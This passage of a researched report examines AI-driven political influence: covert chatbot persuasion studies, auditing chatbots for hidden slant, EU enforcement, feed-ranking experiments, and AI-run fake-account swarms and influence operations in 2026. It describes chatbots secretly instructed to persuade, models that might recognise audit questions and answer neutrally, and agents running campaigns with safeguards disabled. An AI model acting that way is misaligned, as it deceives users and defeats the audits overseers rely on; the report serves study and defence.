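Participants' behavior was less discouraging for a manipulator. The covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the chatbot about as much. Because the researchers paid participants to hold ten conversations a week, this doesn't show whether ordinary customers would stay or leave. Suspicion also rose by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users would probably notice even less.

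Other limits mean that the effect could be smaller or larger in other conditions. The study covered a single issue on which many Americans have no firm opinion, and the researchers expect smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a major election. But their instructions were deliberately mild, and they didn't train the models to persuade. Such training raised the effect by as much as half in an earlier experiment.

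A pilot on the same service is the best reason to doubt a strict trade-off. Some participants used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health and to phrase its web searches to find supporting evidence. Others used a balanced version. Everyone was paid to discuss social media, so the topic came up. Views moved by 0.17 SD, five times the covert effect on UBI, even though the chatbot hid its purpose. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and almost nothing after nine. Because the instructions combined one-sided arguments with one-sided sources, the pilot can't show which of them worked.

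Hiding the purpose therefore seems to weaken a persuader less than having to wait for an opening. People are most exposed to persuasion on subjects they raise themselves, as they do when shopping. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants named any products they thought the chatbot had favoured. On average, 17.9% of the products they named were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. Telling the chatbot to hide its intent cut this to 9.5%. Even when it labelled the sponsored books, the figure was only 35.1%.

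Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, cited by Velez and colleagues, show that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Only about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. A provider that slanted only its replies to those requests could influence some undecided voters, but it would have trouble swaying a whole country's vote.

### How an audit works

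A hidden instruction is much easier to detect in a chatbot's output than in public opinion, because an auditor can collect thousands of answers, while a user sees only a few. The UBI experiment needed survey answers from 2,566 people to find an effect barely distinguishable from zero. But if a chatbot brings up UBI in 3.4% of its conversations, an auditor who held 1,000 similar conversations would expect it to come up in about 34 of them. The unmodified chatbot argued for or against UBI in only a handful of conversations across hundreds of users.

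An audit starts with a fixed list of questions. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put 573 questions about the 2024 US election to 12 models, phrasing each in 22 ways and repeating them nearly every day from July to November. This cost about $45,000, including credits from the AI companies. Some answers should have changed with the news, while others, such as how the election process works, should have stayed the same. The list also included unrelated maths and medical questions as controls. If the maths answers change too, the company has probably updated the whole model, but if only the answers about one candidate change, an auditor has more reason to suspect a targeted edit. The models' answers changed both gradually and abruptly, and some of the abrupt shifts had no known explanation.

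The list should include pairs of opposite questions, such as requests for an essay defending each party's health policy. The auditor then compares the two answers for length, evidence, caveats and refusals. Anthropic tested six models this way in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%. One of Anthropic's models graded the answers, but its grades matched GPT-5's on 92% of a sample. The questions should also vary in tone, because OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral prompts but moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025).

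Repeating the questions shows whether something has changed, but a chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so the auditor needs to know how much variation is normal. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this:

1. Ask each question several times now and several times later.
2. Use software to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
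3. Average the numbers for each period and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question randomly between the two periods, recalculate the similarity, and repeat this many times.
5. Flag a change if fewer than 5% of the shuffles make the periods look at least as different as they really were.

With GPT-4o, the test caught 73 of 77 system prompts that gave the model a religious outlook and all 62 that gave it the outlook of a quiet believer in a conspiracy theory, even though the questions never mentioned the theory. It wrongly flagged 2 of 61 cases where nothing had changed. False positives would be a bigger problem in practice. Someone who checked 100 topics every week would expect about five false alarms a week from chance alone, and even correcting a typo in the system prompt can trigger the test. The test shows that answers have changed, but auditors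 would still need matched questions to see whether the answers now favour one side.

Comparing a chatbot's versions with each other and with other models can help find the cause of a political slant. The New York Times asked Grok 41 questions from a political survey, using system prompts from different times. By 11 July 2025, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reported that a business version without those prompts gave more neutral answers, similar to ChatGPT's or Gemini's. The prompts are therefore the likely cause of the shift.

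Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's test four months later, which seems inconsistent with this result. xAI may have changed the prompt in between, but the tests also measure different things. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still lean one way when someone asks it a direct question, so an audit should test both.

Finally, the auditor asks the same questions while posing as different users. When Cen and colleagues added phrases such as "I am a Democrat", every model's answers changed to some degree. Some of this may just be tailoring meant to help the user. But the auditor would need different user profiles to catch an instruction like the one in the UBI experiment, which told the chatbot to argue against whatever each person already believed. The chatbot pushed supporters one way and opponents the other, so an average over both groups could look balanced.

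### What an audit misses

Cen and colleagues sent their questions through the models' APIs, the connections programmers use, rather than through the chatbots most people talk to. The chatbots limited how many questions one account could ask and adjusted their answers to past chats, so the researchers would have needed new accounts every day. But answers from an API can differ from those in the chatbot. An audit of Grok's business version, for example, would have missed the slant that people on X were seeing.

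A provider could also slant answers only for selected users, such as people in a few closely contested districts or those who have used the service for a year. New test accounts would never see the slant. Volunteers could donate their real conversations, which would cover more kinds of users, but donors may not be typical, and their questions would vary too much to compare easily.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Thousands of survey questions arriving in a fixed order don't look like ordinary use, so a model, or a filter in front of it, could detect them and give careful, neutral answers. An auditor can hide test questions inside everyday requests and keep some of them secret. Varying the questions also makes a test harder to recognise, but it makes changes harder to measure, which is why Cen and colleagues kept theirs fixed. Tests with one question and one answer, like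 Anthropic's, would also miss persuasion that builds up over a long conversation.

Even with a perfect record of a chatbot's answers, auditors would still have to decide what a neutral answer is. The models in the election study most often linked Trump with words such as "divisive" and Kamala Harris with "compassionate". This might be bias or might reflect how people had been writing about the candidates. Auditors can't detect a slant by tracking changes over time if it was there from the first day, or by comparing models if they all share it.

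### Developers' tests and European rules

Developers run some of these tests themselves. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company also tested both models on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Opus responded appropriately 100% of the time and Sonnet 99.8%. In longer simulated conversations with someone trying to run an influence operation, Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

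For the first time, Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview each completed more than half without them.

Apart from the even-handedness scores, these tests measure whether customers could misuse the model. They provide little evidence about whether the company itself might slant it, and no test before release can detect later changes to the system prompt.

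In the European Union, the AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025, and authorities began enforcing the ban on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the ban as covering "particularly harmful systems", including ones that manipulate people. That description might be hard to apply to a slant that moves opinion on one policy by a point. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell users that they are AI, although earlier experiments suggest that knowing this does little to weaken persuasion. A later amendment postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission, but did not delay enforcement of the manipulation ban.

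Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and harmful manipulation is one of them. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The text of the code, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits companies to a full assessment before release, lighter tests at set points and monitoring afterwards. They report what they have done to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Companies that have signed include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

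Under the code, companies mostly check themselves, which is a weak safeguard against deliberate slanting. The AI Office's powers matter more here. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for evaluation and order changes. It can also fine these providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The office prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if that isn't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

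The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. This could help reveal slants that audits miss, since an employee may be able to read a hidden instruction that applies to only a few selected users.

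## What social media feeds do to opinion and hostility

A company that runs a social media feed decides which posts people see and in what order. It can therefore change what people read about politics without writing any posts itself, and it may do so by accident. It doesn't have to wait for users to raise a suitable subject, as a company that wanted to slant a chatbot would.

### How a feed chooses posts

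Most large platforms rank posts by *engagement*, meaning actions such as likes, replies, shares and time spent watching. The ranking works as a loop.

1. The system gathers posts the user could see, often including some from accounts they don't follow.
2. It predicts how likely this user is to react to each post. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) based its ranking on ten kinds of reaction, including lingering on a post for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.
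3. It combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.
4. It records what the user does and uses the record to make later predictions.

Suppose a user has a 2% chance of replying to a calm post about a town budget and a 6% chance of replying to one that insults the councillors who wrote the budget. All else being equal, a feed that ranks posts by predicted replies will put the insult higher, even if the user would reply only to object and nobody programmed a political preference. Writers then notice which posts spread and produce more like them. Fake accounts can also push a post up by reacting to it.

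In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten newest posts from accounts each user followed. They mixed the two sets together and asked the users about every post. The ranked posts expressed more anger than the newest posts (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 standard deviations). Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

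Users said they liked the ranked posts slightly better overall than those in the chronological set, but they valued the ranked political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Letting people choose what they see might not remove the hostility. When the researchers rebuilt each feed from the posts people said they wanted, it contained less anger, mostly because posts from the other political side were gone. Attacks on that side were about as common as before.

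### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a feed ranks posts changes users' opinions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active US users of X to one of its two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. One feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The other used an algorithm to reorder those posts and add some from accounts the user didn't follow.

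About three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed. Opinions changed only among the others, so the main results come from 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

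Each of these estimates is imprecise. The first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 8.7 points. An index of all the questions about policy and current events is better evidence. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). That is about a third of the immediate effect of the overt chatbot conversation about basic income, but it came from ordinary browsing. The researchers detected no change in which party people supported or in *affective polarisation* (dislike of people in the opposing political camp).

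Some participants ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Posts by news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one. For posts by political activists, the shares were 21.5% and 27.3%. The algorithm promoted activists on both sides, but overall it promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

The change in opinion could have happened without anyone intending it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes, on average. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks it may be a by-product of competition for attention. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company. But the experiment can't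 rule out a deliberate choice, since a company could produce the same pattern on purpose.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political opinions, probably because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. While it was on, people came across conservative activists and followed some of them. Among people who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. People who had used the algorithm for years had probably followed such accounts long before the experiment. Switching it off didn't undo those follows, and a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the activists would keep appearing.

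The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers had to infer that the opinions would last. The extra followers are too few to account for the whole shift, unless people who already followed conservative accounts began following many more. Posts that the algorithm inserted probably mattered too. People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from people who accept the default.

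About 21% of US adults use X, according to a Pew estimate another expert gave Science Media Centre Spain. If the algorithm had moved all of them by 5.5 points on the Trump question, national opinion would have moved by about 1.2 points. That is probably an overestimate, because occasional users see fewer of the posts. A shift of that size in votes could still decide a close election, but it falls far short of turning a population against its own interests.

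### Raising and lowering hostility

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of changing only the ranking of hostile political posts, whereas X's algorithm changes many things about a feed at once. The study later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model scored political posts for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and the researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. A browser extension then reordered people's X feeds as they loaded, without X's help.

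The experiment followed 1,256 people for ten days in the summer of 2024. Feeds were normal for the first three days and reordered for the other seven. Some participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, which cut their exposure by 91%. Others got about 11 extra hostile posts a day, which raised their exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group.

The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ratings were 2.11 points warmer among people who had seen less hostility (0.15 to 4.06) and 2.48 points colder among people who had seen more (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers equate these effects with about 3 and 3.6 years of change in such feelings in the United States. That comparison applies only to the size of the effects, since nobody checked whether they lasted beyond that day. While browsing, people also felt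 about 5 points less angry if they saw less hostility and about 5 points angrier if they saw more, but that difference wasn't detectable in the final survey.

Hidden persuasion by a chatbot made people slightly more suspicious, but in this study 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The changes to their feeds also had no significant effect on how long they spent there. A company could probably make a feed more hostile without most users noticing. It could also make a feed calmer without losing much business, although a study of this size would not detect a small loss.

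In one experiment, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones, although other experiments have found that toxic posts increase engagement. Ranking may therefore spread some hostility just by favouring politics, but that wouldn't explain why Twitter's ranking favoured angrier political posts in the 2023 audit.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test around the 2024 election. They applied five alternative rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months and analysed data from 9,386 people, including a control group. Some of the rankings favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added news from a range of outlets. On average, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100, as they felt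 warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

If the effect of a calmer feed kept building up, six months should have produced a larger effect than one week, but apparently it didn't. This comparison is only suggestive, because the treatments were different and the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

### Facebook experiments and leaving social media

Researchers who worked with Meta during the 2020 US election found much less effect. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed some users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. For three months, such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of the eight political attitudes they tested measurably changed.

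Another experiment, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), moved people to chronological feeds. They spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their political attitudes didn't change, and neither did the attitudes of people who saw fewer reshared posts, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

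A more drastic test is to pay people to stay off social media. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers paid 27% of them to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the vote, and the rest to stay off for one week. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 2,246 people during the 2022 French presidential election and compares it with earlier ones in the United States and Bosnia and Herzegovina.

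| Place and year | What changed | For how long | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 | People left Facebook | About a month | −0.06 SD, not distinguishable from zero |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina, 2019 | People left Facebook | About a week | Ethnic polarisation rose |
| US, 2020 | People left Facebook | Six weeks | −0.031 SD (−0.062 to 0.000) |
| US, 2020 | People left Instagram | Six weeks | −0.030 SD (−0.064 to 0.003) |
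| US, 2020 | A third less like-minded content on Facebook | Three months | None detected |
| France, 2022 | People left Facebook | About three weeks | Close to zero |
| US, 2024–25 | New rankings on three platforms | Up to six months | −0.027 SD |

The figures are for affective polarisation, except in Bosnia, where the study measured feelings between ethnic groups. In France, the researchers found no effect on feelings towards parties, ideological groups or people with immigrant backgrounds.

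### Why the results differ

The experiments' results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. Leaving Facebook in 2020 reduced polarisation by 0.031 SD, which Allcott and colleagues do not count as significant after adjusting for the many outcomes they tested. The new rankings reduced it by 0.027 SD, which Stray and colleagues do count as significant. The experiment on like-minded content could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more, over four times the effect of the new rankings. All three results are compatible with a small effect on polarisation, and nearly compatible with no effect.

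The effect on opinions in the X experiment is harder to reconcile with the other findings, though differences between the platforms probably explain part of the discrepancy. Political posts were about 7% of what the typical Facebook user saw in 2020, but nearly half of the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues recorded, so reordering a Facebook feed mostly moves nonpolitical posts.

Whether an experiment switches the algorithm on or off may matter as much. The chronological-feed experiment with Meta only switched it off, and doing that on X had no political effect either. Nobody has published a comparable test of switching Facebook's algorithm on for people who had never used it.

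The studies also measured different outcomes. The 2020 study of leaving Facebook measured how far apart the parties were on issues such as immigration, and that distance can stay the same even if a feed moves everyone to the right. The study also found that leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced support for Trump, but the effect narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Views about current events are also probably less fixed than feelings about a party people have disliked for years.

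Timing is a weaker explanation. In the autumn of 2020, voters heard about politics everywhere, so one source may have made little difference, whereas the X experiment took place over a year before an election. But reranking feeds had effects even during the 2024 campaign.

Some experiments may also have tested the wrong cause. Reducing like-minded posts makes sense if people become hostile because they hear only their own side. Reason's *Social Media Interaction Does Not Improve Political Knowledge* describes researcher Petter Törnberg's argument that digital media bring people into more contact with opponents and sort them more thoroughly into two camps. If he is right, changing whose posts people see would have less effect than changing how hostile the posts are, which is roughly what the experiments found.

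### Polarisation over years and outside the United States

None of these experiments lasted more than about six months. Over the longer run, affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, according to an estimate cited by Allcott and colleagues. Facebook opened in 2004, so social media can't have caused all of that growth, though it may have helped the growth continue.

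Researchers often express their effects as years of this trend, but the result depends on which estimate they use. Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5-point effect with about two and a half years, using a rise of 0.6 points a year. Dividing their 0.027 SD effect by a rise of 0.021 SD a year gives about 1.3 years.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that occur only when a whole platform changes. When one person leaves Facebook, their friends still use it, as do journalists and politicians. If every feed rewarded calmer posts, politicians might write them, and the effect would be larger than in the experiments. Politicians might also find new ways to get attention, which would make the effect smaller. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen cities for a year and comparing those cities with the others.

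The Bosnian result is a reason not to assume that other countries resemble the United States. The effect of leaving a platform depends on what replaces it. The study took place around the anniversary of the Srebrenica genocide, and its researchers suggest that people who stayed on Facebook may have seen expressions of regret from other ethnic groups, while those who left talked mostly with their own group.

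Online hostility may also come partly from the surrounding society. In *Social media users experience more political hostility*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found that users reported more political hostility in less democratic and more unequal countries. Surveys like this can't establish causation. The experiment planned in *Testing the casual impact of social media reduction around the globe* would help, because it would have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks.

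### Whether hostility damages collective decisions

Researchers disagree about whether colder feelings towards the other party make a country worse at governing itself. Stray and colleagues cite studies that link this affective polarisation to intolerance, weaker support for democratic rules and sometimes violence, but they acknowledge others that find little connection. In their own experiment, feelings towards the parties changed, but support for partisan violence did not. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, which might make cooperation easier, though this was also measured by survey rather than by behaviour.

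The 2020 experiments on leaving social media come closer to measuring what citizens do. Leaving Facebook or Instagram had no detectable effect on voter turnout or on whether people considered the election legitimate, even though false claims of fraud were circulating widely. It did reduce political activity, mainly posting about politics and signing petitions. People who left Facebook also knew less about the news. So the platform seems to have helped people take part in politics, a benefit that a polarisation score would not measure, even if it also made them slightly more hostile.

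A more direct test would put members of both parties in small groups after several weeks on different feeds. Each group would have to agree on how to spend real money on a local project, and would lose the money if it couldn't. If groups from the more hostile feed failed more often, that would be evidence that the feed damages collective decisions. At present there is much better evidence that feeds change feelings than that those feelings change what a society can decide.

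### Detecting a slanted feed

As with chatbots, a slant in what people see is easier to detect than a shift in what they believe. Gauthier and colleagues recorded about 268,000 posts from each kind of feed, enough to show clearly that the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts by 2.5 percentage points. Their estimates of the effect on opinion were much less certain. Volunteers with a browser extension could repeat the recording every month and look for sudden changes.

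Such an audit would miss phones, where most people use social media. It would also tend to understate an algorithm's influence, because the chronological feed used for comparison already includes posts from accounts that people followed because the algorithm recommended them.

Intent would be even harder to establish. A post may rank highly because users react to it or because someone at the company raised its score. To tell which, an auditor would compare posts from each side that the system predicted would get equal engagement, and check whether one side still ranked higher. Only the platform has those predictions, and it can change the ranking partway through an audit without telling anyone.

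## How fake accounts create the appearance of agreement

A social media feed usually shows a post's likes and comments. Readers use these to judge the post, so an outsider with no control over the feed's ranking can still influence readers by adding likes and comments. An *influence operation* is an organised campaign to shift opinion or behaviour, usually while hiding who runs it. Many operations use accounts that appear to belong to unconnected people. If these accounts all back the same view, they create *synthetic consensus*, the false appearance that many independent people agree.

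### Why people treat agreement as evidence

Trusting agreement is often reasonable because independent people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose a resident puts the odds at 10 to 1 against the town's water being contaminated, and each neighbour is three times as likely to complain about the taste if it is. One complaint changes the odds to 10 to 3 against. Five independent complaints multiply the original odds of contamination by 243 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), making them about 24 to 1 in favour.

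If one person runs all five accounts, the five complaints should count as at most one, and the odds stay at 10 to 3 against. If that person would have complained whatever the water was like, the complaints shouldn't count at all. The resident reasoned correctly but was wrong about where the comments came from.

Real neighbours aren't fully independent either, since all five might have read the same rumour. Fake accounts make this problem worse, and they can also start it by planting a claim. Real people who then repeat the claim add no new evidence for it.

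People also judge what is acceptable or safe by what others say and do. For example, some will join a protest only after enough others have. A crowd can influence people this way as long as they believe it exists, even if it is wrong.

Even a single fake sign of approval can attract real approval. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, added one fake up-vote to randomly chosen comments on a news site. The next reader was 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and its final score was 25% higher on average. Fake down-votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The experiment measured votes on comments, which are much easier to influence than political beliefs.

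### From copied posts to AI swarms

Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated one script, often on a fixed schedule, so that a platform's algorithm would treat a topic as popular. The repetition also made the accounts easier to link to each other. *AI swarms* are many AI-run accounts with lasting identities that coordinate and adapt with little human direction. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that:

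1. keep persistent identities and memories;
2. work towards shared goals while varying their tone and content;
3. adapt in real time to people's responses and to signals from the platform;
4. need little human oversight;
5. can work across several platforms.

A fake account could discuss gardening for six months before mentioning a vote, and remember which neighbours had been friendly. Anyone who looked up its history would see what seemed to be an ordinary life. A hundred of these accounts could argue for the same conclusion in different words and for different reasons.

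The paper predicts that swarms of fake accounts will fake agreement inside rival communities, so that people on each side think a view has support on both. The swarms might also tell each community a different false story, harass critics until they leave public life, or discourage particular groups from voting. In the most extreme prediction, swarms spread so much doubt about courts and election officials that people accept a postponed election. Exposing the swarms could also do damage, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting real ones.

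Schroeder and colleagues call their predictions of these harms "conditional claims". Some of the technology and tactics involved already existed when their paper came out in January 2026. Deepfakes had appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network was copying articles across hundreds of websites that few people visited, apparently so that AI models would learn from them. Documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, described AI personas that adapt in real time and avoid detection, according to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025). But GoLaxy's description of its own product doesn't show that the product works, and Schroeder and colleagues document no swarm that had caused the harms they predict.

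*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and measured how the agents' beliefs changed. Because the researchers configured those belief variables themselves, the results may help people test defences but provide little evidence of how real people would respond.

### The operations of 2026

In September 2026, the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) described campaigns in which AI agents handled every stage, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. The operators had downloaded Chinese open models, which no company can switch off, and had disabled the safeguards in most cases. According to a reprint of the investigation, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), US officials and researchers traced two campaigns to state-backed groups in China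 and Iran, and two more to private Israeli companies.

OpenAI described three other operations, which had used ChatGPT. It reported one in August, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and two in October, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (2026). It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts.

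| Operator | Method | Scale and audience | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed Iranian group | AI agents posed as Americans in major cities and tagged journalists and politicians | Nearly 80,000 followers | Followers only |
| IntelEye, an Israeli company | AI agents commented on Israel's election, for and against Benjamin Netanyahu | About 1,000 working accounts, according to the company; thousands, according to a US official | Little success, according to the company |
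| Russian group, reported in August | Posts promoted a fake expert body, the International Burke Institute | Few views for most posts; some Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low end of level 3 |
| Russian group ("Dark Clark") | A front think tank and fake leaked documents | Several Latin American countries | Level 5; operators reported news coverage |
| Iranian group ("Bogus Bylines") | Seven invented journalists sent articles to publications | Almost 100 articles | Publication by real outlets |

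The Chinese campaign used the same agent-based method as the first two in the table. The people who described the agent campaigns to the newspaper said they were all crude. But the Iranian one had several features of a swarm, since its accounts had identities, coordinated their messages and needed little human help. It is less clear whether they learned from people's responses.

Even if its 80,000 followers were all real American adults, they would make up only about 0.03% of US adults. If each moved by 13 points out of 100, the immediate effect of a conversation with AI in the contest against champion debaters, average opinion would move by 0.004 points. This calculation leaves out people who saw the accounts' comments under other people's posts, but that audience would have to be enormous to shift the average noticeably.

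IntelEye denies that it ran an influence campaign. Its co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research into how people could misuse AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with either a test or an attempt to inflame an argument.

The operations OpenAI described relied more on false credentials than on large crowds. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) recounts how one of the invented Iranian journalists, "Ervin B. Hoskins", warned readers of a small Florida newspaper about the consequences of war with Iran. Articles under his name also appeared in Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor. Seven bylines in different publications look like seven independent judgements, so together they form a small synthetic consensus aimed at editors as well as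 readers. Editors published almost 100 articles, but that count doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their minds.

The Burke Institute used the reputations of real people by listing experts who had never heard of it and others who had died before it was founded (Fortune, 2026). Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere (Constantinescu, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, 2026). *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) judged the institute's reach modest but the effort put into making it look credible significant.

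The Dark Clark operation employed real people. Its Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Russian operators apparently ran the center through an invented woman called Mia Clark, while local staff did genuine research without knowing who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of the operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some of it aimed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

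Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) noted that Dark Clark was the first level 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. Level 5 normally means that a celebrity or another influential person has amplified the material. None of the five operations that OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 had scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and people seem to have done much of the published research, so the higher rating isn't good evidence that AI made the propaganda more effective. The rating also measures how far material spread, which can be a long way without changing anyone's mind.

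Those reports to superiors are weak evidence of success, because the operators had a strong incentive to exaggerate. When OpenAI checked the campaigns they mentioned, it found that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

AI-run accounts have not become standard either. Two Six Technologies, a US technology company, tracked Russian and Chinese fake accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. Each country had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout, and the number of posts fell by half. The operators mostly reused old accounts instead of having AI agents create new ones.

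### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

In an experiment from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their past posts.

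Users of this forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. In their instructions, the researchers falsely told the AI that users had consented. The researchers argued that the subject was important and that disclosure would have ruined the experiment, and said one of them had read every comment before it was posted. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion using copies of the forum's posts, without experimenting on the forum's users. After the complaints, the researchers decided not to publish.

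The result is also hard to interpret. People who post on this forum have promised to be open to changing their minds. A delta doesn't show that the change lasted. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, so the two may have differed in which posts they answered and how quickly. The comparison can't separate the effect of a made-up trauma counsellor's argument from the effect of the false authority. The experiment tested individual comments, so it provides no direct evidence about what happens when dozens of fake people agree.

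### Producing propaganda and persuading people

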